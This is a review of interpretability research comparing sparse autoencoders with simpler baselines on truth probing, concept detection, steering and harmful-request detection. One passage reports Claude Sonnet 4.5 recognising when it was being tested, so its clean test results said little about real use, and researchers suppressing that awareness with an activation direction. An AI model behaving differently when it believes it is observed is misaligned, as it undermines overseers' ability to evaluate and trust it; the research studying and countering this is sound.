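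Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, because a linear map can't act as an arbitrary lookup table. But this assumes the network represents the relevant variables linearly. If it doesn't, a linear map may miss an algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, and see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the map to get a better match.

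A looser restriction is to fix the size and training of the map in advance and apply the same procedure to a random network. Sutter and colleagues found that a perfect match required a less complex map as training progressed, so at a suitable level of complexity a trained network should match better than an untrained one. Testing on new kinds of input would also expose a map that had memorised its training examples, but not a map that had itself learned to compute the algorithm.

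The original Othello experiments show that a nonlinear probe can be informative under such limits. The probe recovered the colours of the discs from the trained network but not from a randomly initialised one.

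## 2022 to 2025: Elaborate methods against simple ones on known tasks

On Othello-GPT, a linear probe eventually did better than the nonlinear one. In several other comparisons between 2022 and 2025, an elaborate method seemed to work, and then a simpler one that read the same activations worked about as well or better. Most involved sparse autoencoders, and the researchers usually knew beforehand which concept they wanted to detect or change. Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that this is the wrong kind of task for them.

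### Finding true statements without labels

Language models sometimes produce false statements, for example because they imitate common misconceptions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to determine whether statements are true from a model's activations rather than its output, using a probe trained without labels for which statements are true. They called this contrast-consistent search.

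The method starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write out each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One statement in this contrast pair is true, but the method uses no labels showing which. The activations for the two statements differ for at least two reasons: the statements end in different words, and only one is true. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.

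They then train a linear probe that gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
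| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the total unchanged, so the method can't tell "true" from "false". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test data and reported the better accuracy, which gives the method a small advantage from the labels.

They tested six models on ten datasets. These are the average accuracies, leaving out one model whose training had included most of the datasets:

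| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, adjusted so that it gives both answers equally often | 67.2% |
| Top principal component of the contrast pairs | 70.1% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

The third row is the simple baseline, principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of data varies most. Here the data are the differences between the two statements in each pair, after the averages are subtracted. The baseline gained 2.9 points over the adjusted answers, compared with 4.0 for contrast-consistent search. Most of the performance therefore came from the contrast pairs, and very little from the new training objective.

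The similarity is less of a coincidence than it looks. Let x and y be the scores of the two statements along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction, so

variance of (x − y) = average of x² + average of y² − 2 × (average of xy)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when x and y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Principal component analysis finds the direction with the largest variance, so it favors roughly what the special objective was designed to reward. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote contrast-consistent search as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation used in principal component analysis. Their version has an exact solution and performs about as well as the original.

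Knowing where the performance comes from also helps predict when the method will fail. Suppose true statements score +1 and false ones −1 along some direction. The difference within a pair is then +2 if the right answer is "Yes" and −2 if it is "No". If the two answers are equally common, the variance of these differences is 4. If 90% of the right answers are "Yes", the variance falls to 1.44, and some other property may vary more. If all of them are "Yes", the variance is zero, because subtracting the averages removes the difference between true and false statements along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No".

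All the original experiments used balanced questions. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced questions can make this method and others based on contrast pairs fail. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that, more generally, the most prominent difference left after removing the one between "Yes" and "No" may not be what the model knows.

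Burns and colleagues also had some evidence that the probe finds information the model's answers don't show. When they put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's accuracy, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers.

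### Probes on 113 datasets

If the entries of a sparse autoencoder stand for concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should learn better from poor data than one that can combine thousands of raw activations in any way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and repeated the core experiments on a Llama model.

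For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 entries whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear probe on those entries. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

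With dozens of autoencoders to choose from, some will beat the baselines on a given test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether autoencoders would help someone who already had the baselines. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, first choosing from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and autoencoder probes together.

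Under ordinary conditions the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by training on as few as two examples, making one class much rarer than the other, or randomly flipping up to half of the training labels. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement at any level of difficulty.

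In a fourth test, the new examples differed in kind from the training examples, such as being in another language or naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. An ordinary linear probe often did better on these examples than the autoencoder probe. One autoencoder entry, described as "mentions of living rooms", was largely tied to English. It scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it was not active on the French phrase at all.

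Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank the entries by relevance and dropped the ones that seemed irrelevant. This raised the scores on two of the shifted tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered them, so misleading entries were only a small part of the problem.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Their probes used each entry's highest activity anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had so far used only the last token. When they tried the whole text too, the autoencoder probes started to look much better:

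| Autoencoder probe | Baselines | Datasets won by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The middle row is an unfair comparison because only the autoencoder probe uses the whole text. Taking the maximum of each raw activation doesn't make it fair, since single neurons often have no clear meaning and this baseline works poorly. The attention-pooled probe learns two directions. One sets each token's weight, and the other predicts the property from the weighted average. If three tokens score 0, 3 and 0 for relevance, their weights are about 4.5%, 91% and 4.5%, so the prediction depends mostly on the second token. With the attention-pooled probe as the baseline, more than half of the autoencoder's wins disappeared.

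Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They point out that another favourable result also relied on last-token baselines. They add that the studies differ in other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole disagreement.

The autoencoders seemed more useful for finding faults in the datasets. In a task that involved telling human text from ChatGPT text, an entry that responded mainly to punctuation scored 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. But the ordinary linear probe would have revealed this too, since it was most active on punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

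The result was more favourable to autoencoders on the grammar dataset mentioned earlier. Both a single autoencoder entry and the ordinary probe could be used to find errors in the official labels. Kantamneni and colleagues then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote differed from the official label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the single entry matched the vote considerably more often than the ordinary probe did. This may be because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights learns some of the errors in its training labels, while a classifier that uses a single entry has too few weights to learn many of them.

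Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy for usefulness, and accept that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only slightly. They also tested eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a small upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* leaves open whether a future autoencoder design will do better.

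### AxBench

Probing only tests whether a method can read a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both reading and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of autoencoder entries, so each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, had an entry that was supposed to represent it.

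Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, which another language model helped produce. The detection test also included harder negative examples, in which a related word appears with a different meaning.

Difference-in-means is the simplest method that uses activations. It finds a direction for a concept by subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from the average activations of texts with it. The prompting baseline has another language model write an instruction that asks for the concept, then puts that instruction before the user's request.

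A language model judged each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it responded to the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any mark is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0. Wu and colleagues used half of the requests to choose the steering strength for each method and concept, and scored the methods on the other half.

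| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
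| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the autoencoder's deficit in detection came from how its entry was chosen. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to find the best entry, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The low first score reflects bad descriptions as much as bad entries, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions partly caused it. But this selection requires the same labelled examples as difference-in-means, and the autoencoder still does slightly worse.

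The classifier in the last row of the table scored 0.914 using only word counts, not the model's activations. The artificial texts probably contain enough telltale words for this to work. A score above 0.9 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a concept inside the model.

The methods rank quite differently on steering. The linear probe, which is almost the best detector, is one of the worst ways to steer, since a probe can rely on differences that have little effect on what the model writes. Similarly, the better-chosen autoencoder entries detected concepts much better than the original ones but did not steer any better.

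Difference-in-means beat the autoencoder on steering, but both scores are low on a scale of 0 to 2, and it won only 58.7% of head-to-head comparisons. Prompting beat both methods by a far larger margin. This is not very surprising for this task, because a model that follows instructions will usually mention the Golden Gate Bridge when asked. Steering is more interesting when asking doesn't work, and AxBench doesn't test that.

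### Better ways to choose an entry

*AxBench* provoked several replies, mostly about how to choose an entry. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes entries that respond to a concept in the text the model reads from entries that make the model write about it. To tell them apart, the paper applies the logit lens to each entry's direction to find the tokens that the direction promotes most. An entry gets a high input score if these tokens match the text on which it is active, and a high output score if they match what the model writes when steered with the entry.

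Entries with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were fairly ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This would explain why choosing entries by their activity improved detection but not steering in *AxBench*. The evidence covers only the Gemma 2 family of models and steering with one entry at a time.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that autoencoders can come close to LoRA on AxBench. LoRA scored 0.615 in the original comparison, so this would put autoencoders well ahead of difference-in-means but still behind prompting. The original result therefore underestimated how well a good entry can perform. However, the improvement depends on labelled examples to choose and describe the entries, and a main attraction of autoencoders was that they did not need any.

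Choosing entries remains difficult even with labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the usual approach, taking the entries most strongly associated with a behaviour, does not give the best steering. Autoencoders often split a concept over several entries, and the paper suggests using a simple baseline, a linear probe, to choose additional entries whose directions are similar to the probe's.

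Simple directions still do well in more recent tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for steering a model to answer in a particular language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on autoencoder entries. But the two scores come from different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, even in prompts that contain a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They had expected a probe based on a few autoencoder entries to do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, because it would pick up the essential concepts and ignore accidental features of the training data.

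The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some prompts only looked harmful. In training, for example, a prompt might ask the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The test used different harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms.

An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder entry did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 entries were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite.

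The team suspected that they had trained their autoencoders on too little conversation, since the training data was ordinary text formatted as user prompts. Further training on real conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The near-perfect linear probe shows that the activations contained the information, and another experiment suggests that the autoencoders, which never reconstruct activations exactly, discarded some of it. A linear probe trained on the original autoencoder's reconstruction lost only about 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The discarded information seems to matter mainly in cases unlike the training data, which are often the ones a safety monitor most needs to get right.

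Smith and colleagues consider several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would need many entries to represent it. The autoencoder may also have learned the relevant concepts badly. Or it may represent misleading cues as clearly as relevant ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few entries would not make it more likely to use the relevant ones. Smith and colleagues think a mixture of these is likely.

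The autoencoder did, however, help the team clean the data. They noticed that its entry for question marks separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar faults before training the final probes. Without the autoencoder, the ordinary probe might have learned these faults and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues accept that simpler methods might have found the faults too, as they did in the experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues.

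In the discussion under the post, Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test whether autoencoders break activations down into the right concepts. Marks argued that even a perfect breakdown might not produce a probe that generalises better, because it is a separate hypothesis that relying on a few sensible concepts helps a probe generalise. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the autoencoder's entries and rule some in or out. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar with a language model as the judge, and it helped only a little.

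Another commenter suggested that a model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. An autoencoder that captured the model's concept exactly would then describe the model better than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but score worse. The commenter proposed instead predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. This seems a good suggestion if the goal is to explain the model. But DeepMind's team wanted to catch harmful requests, so the benchmark's definition is the relevant one.

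A member of the team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap implied the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. The failure on this task was also only one of several reasons the team decided to give autoencoders less priority.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests for it. The model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

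Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts describing a test with those on prompts describing a conversation with a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, the model seemed to treat the tests as real conversations, and the researchers could use the tests again. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple difference.

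This is only one comparison, but it involved a leading model of the time and a problem its developers needed to solve before release, whereas AxBench used much smaller models and artificial tasks. The researchers also knew exactly which concept they wanted to suppress and could easily write prompts with and without it.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

*Position* (2025) makes the main defence of autoencoders. It argues that the negative results all concern tasks, such as probing and steering, in which the researcher supplies the concept. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a hospital might want to know which features of its patients' records predict an illness, or an auditor might look for unsuspected properties that bias a model's decisions. Nobody can train a probe for a concept that nobody has thought of, so losing to probes should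 not discourage people from using autoencoders for discovery.

This is a fair description of the evidence. The question marks in DeepMind's data are a small example of such a discovery, and Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed them with linear probes alone. Nanda likewise reports that autoencoders are good for generating explanations nobody expected, but do worse than probes and steering directions when the concept is known.

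Autoencoders are not necessarily the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a very similar fault in a dataset by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. They do see one advantage for autoencoders in principle, because they can list separately the features that a probe may mix into a single direction. Autoencoders also have a practical advantage, because public collections of their entries with descriptions already exist. Both arguments are reasonable, but a claim about discovery needs a comparison with other methods, such as reading the data, clustering it or questioning the model.

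*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders with random baselines, partly because a supposed discovery may not be real.

### Which method a strong baseline counts against

When a simple method matches an autoencoder, people can think less of autoencoders, because the task was easier than it seemed and success on it proves less, or less of interpretability as a whole, because fewer tasks require it. Marks argued in the same discussion that the right mix of the two depends on the baseline, and gave three examples.

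In the first example, teams tried to discover the hidden objective of a model that others had trained for this test. Autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data by meaning, which does not use the model's activations. According to Marks, this result counts almost entirely against interpretability as a whole. In the second example, the linear probe found faults in datasets. People learned something by examining what the probe responded to, so this result only favors one interpretability technique over another.

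The third example is a classifier whose judgements about people's biographies depended partly on gender. Marks and colleagues had used autoencoder entries to identify and remove gender's influence. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, again without using activations.

Marks counts a linear probe as a baseline from outside interpretability if people only use it as a classifier and never look at its direction, even though it reads the model's activations. By that standard, DeepMind's results on harmful requests count against interpretability in general. They also show that access to activations can be very useful even when nobody tries to understand them. The Sonnet 4.5 case is different, because the researchers chose a direction for what it was supposed to mean and used it to change the model's behaviour. The simple method was therefore itself a success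 for interpretability, and the result counts only against the autoencoder.

Marks expects interpretability to be most useful when no available data can separate the behaviour people want from the behaviour they don't. For example, a model might say what it takes to be true, or what it expects people to believe. The two give the same answer on any question that people can answer correctly themselves, so labelled examples can't distinguish them. Contrast-consistent search was an attempt to solve much the same problem.

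In the biographies example, the aim was likewise to remove the influence of gender without labelled data that separated gender from occupation. Marks accepts that this demonstration is weaker than it first seemed, because deleting words worked, but thinks the argument still holds for harder cases. Another participant doubts that such cases will be common, since developers willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put the same work into collecting better data.

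## 2025 to 2026: Random networks and random features as controls

When researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts nobody has thought of, they have no labels to check the results against. They usually take an entry to be a concept the model has learned if the texts on which it is most active have something in common.

If entries from random networks have convincing descriptions almost as often as entries from trained ones, a convincing description is hardly any evidence that the network has learned the concept. In 2025 and 2026, one group of researchers scored entries from random networks, and another scored autoencoders that were themselves partly random.

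### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three randomised versions of each model. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the network. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained word embeddings. The third was a copy of the model saved before any training.

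They also included a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word occurred, so "cat" never had the same embedding twice.

To score each entry, a language model first wrote an explanation of it from the texts that activated it most strongly. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in some texts were the ones that activate the entry. This test, called fuzzing, is scored by AUC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

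In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random networks roughly as well as those of trained ones. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who used such scores to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

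The noise control suggests why random networks do so well. Even if the embedding of "cat" is random, it is the same every time, and the random layers process it the same way. An autoencoder can therefore devote an entry to "cat", and a language model will correctly explain that the entry responds to the word "cat". But this explanation describes something that was already in the text.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had not shown. They used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. An entry that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was mostly lower and did not show the same rise. But high entropy alone doesn't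 show abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy too.

They consider two explanations for the readable entries. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose the activations are a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction, plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

Here z lists how active each feature is and the columns of D are the directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

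Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

W changes the features' directions but not z, which is still mostly zeros. If "cat" had the direction (1, 0) and W turns it into (0.3, −1.2), every "cat" still moves the activations along a single direction, which an autoencoder can find.

The second explanation is that random layers add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed structured data and pure noise through a small random network. Autoencoders could compress the two outputs almost equally well, although the structured data had been much easier to compress than the noise before passing through the network. Passing word vectors through a random network also made them easier to compress. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiments don't show which matters more in a full language model.

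The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised title is about the metrics, and the revised text says that autoencoders may still capture much more from trained networks than from random ones. The result may also be specific to language. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. One possible reason is that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that the word "serendipitous" is.

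### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each dictionary entry is active. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each entry, much like the cat score, and keeps only the strongest entries. The decoder holds one direction per entry, which determines what the entry stands for in the activations. It rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active entries, each scaled by its entry's strength.

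They trained three baselines on the same data as an ordinary autoencoder:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each entry has a random direction that never changes, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, so chance largely determines which texts activate an entry. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which means staying within about 37 degrees of it.

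The third baseline came from observing an ordinary autoencoder during training. After 5% of training, the autoencoder explained 80% of the variation in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly changed.

The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. To test interpretability, one language model described an entry and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated it, when half of them did. For sparse probing, the researchers chose the entry that best separated examples with and without a concept, and trained a probe on that entry alone. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both tests.

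The causal editing test replaced the values of some entries on the word "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

They summarise the results as 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The detailed results for one common autoencoder design, averaged over three runs, are more mixed:

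| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe on one entry | Probe on five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On interpretability, the soft-frozen version did almost as well as the fully trained one, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of the entries scored above 0.7. Across all the models, layers and designs in the detailed comparison, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is therefore too strong, but the margins on sparse probing are surprisingly small. Korznikov and colleagues attribute these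 small margins to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of entries a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The reference point for the causal editing scores is 0.5. An edit that never changes anything gets this score because it averages 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. In one experiment on Llama-3-8B, a frozen-decoder baseline explained none of the variance and its probe did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained autoencoder. In a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test was practically useless there. In the layer shown in the table, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better than doing nothing, and only the soft-frozen version did as well as the trained one.

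The soft-frozen version is not very random, though. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature, and infer that the baseline can't have learned meaningful directions. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction)

The learned part can have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful feature, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder also learns without restriction. When the limit was raised from 0.8 to 0.95, the learned part could still reach about 0.31, and the causal editing score fell to 0.681. These results show that causal editing doesn't require accurate directions, but they are much weaker evidence that it works with random ones.

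### Data with known features

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the dictionary entries can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations and counted how many of the original directions had a close match in each autoencoder's dictionary.

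When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. One closely matched only 3. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, found 99.9% of the features. TopK serves as a positive control, since its success shows that the task was possible.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the same three found only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK found 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. This is discouraging for auditing, because rare features may be the ones an auditor most wants to discover.

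The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts. TopK also lost its advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions again performed nearly as well as the trained one. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong dictionary, but the percentages don't measure how many of a language model's features an autoencoder misses.

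### Bad features or bad measures?

These results could mean that the entries are not meaningful, since learning them adds so little, or that they are meaningful but the measures are too crude to show it. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second reading and describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgement on autoencoders.

The artificial data and the disappointing results on practical tasks support the first reading. The rise in entropy that Heap found in trained networks supports the second. So does the ablation experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, where removing an entry harmed the prediction of its named concept far more often than removing a matched control did.

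If the second reading is right, a better measure should separate trained autoencoders from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) proposes two such measures for image models, using bird photos that people had labelled with attributes such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. The first measure finds up to three entries that together are active on the photos with a given label, and scores how well their activity matches the label.

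A good match could still be a coincidence, for instance if most striped birds in the collection sit on branches. The second measure therefore uses pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image generator turned a solid belly into a striped one and left the rest of the bird alone, and the researchers checked whether the "striped" entries switched on and the "solid" entries switched off:

score = (average change in entries for the added attribute) − (average change in entries for the removed one)

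If the "striped" entries switch on in 60% of the pairs and the "solid" ones switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. Entries unrelated to the attributes score about 0.

Both measures dropped clearly for untrained autoencoders and for random activations, and the second measure fell almost to zero. Three older measures did not drop consistently. One barely changed, one showed no change on the bird photos, and one scored the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones. Trained autoencoders therefore learn something about human concepts that some popular measures miss, but they recovered much less of the labelled information than a linear probe on the original activations.

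Klotz and colleagues only partly answer Korznikov's challenge, because they compared against an untrained autoencoder. That is easier to beat than one with a trained encoder and partly trained directions, which they did not test. Their measures also need labels, so they can't assess an entry for a concept nobody has labelled.

### Noise in the benchmarks

Small differences between autoencoders are also hard to interpret because the measures are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. For a probe on one entry, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.692 and 0.721 in the table above is smaller than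 that, although those figures are averages of three runs.

More seriously, scores on two of the tests fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training had made it worse. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It then ablates the entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Its scores declined when it ablated 500 entries. Targeted probe perturbation showed the same decline. Chanin advises against using either test.

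The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets, assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues, instead of the usual five. Even this test was poor at separating variants of a single design. Chanin trained four similar autoencoders from three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

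Reconstruction can improve while entries become less dependable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same TopK entries stayed active. Allowing 128 active entries at a time instead of 32 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rare entry stayed active after paraphrasing fell from 64.5% to 49.7%.

Automatic interpretability scores have similar problems. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the language model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did, for all four scoring methods and both language models tested. For the simulation score that OpenAI had used on neurons, the random draw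 alone accounted for 59% of the variation on the smaller model, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

Fuzzing, the score Heap and colleagues mainly used, was unreliable under every kind of variation. Reliability was measured on a scale where 1 means that each entry keeps its score and values below 0.5 count as poor. Fuzzing's reliability was about 0.25 when just the explanations were paraphrased. Detection, a simpler test in which the language model judges whether a text activates the entry at all, had reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.93.

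This matters most to people who pick individual entries by their scores. The ten best entries on one random draw often overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict. Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 entries, and van der Ben and colleagues found that averages were fairly stable under most conditions. Heap's comparison also gave similar results with detection, so the main finding probably doesn't depend on the weaknesses of fuzzing.

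### Explanations as statistical estimates

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against a null hypothesis.

The dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs because the analysis tested many small regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests. If an analysis tests 10,000 regions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will find about 500 responses in a brain that has none. Searching 73,728 dictionary entries for the best match for a concept creates the same problem. Klotz and colleagues observed it in untrained autoencoders, whose matching scores rose with the size of the dictionary.

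The salmon study was one of several embarrassments for brain imaging. In a later study, research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. Psychology went through a similar crisis, and psychologists responded by using stricter statistical corrections and larger samples, and by registering analyses before carrying them out. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt similar habits.

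Their test for a single finding is simple. Apply the method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

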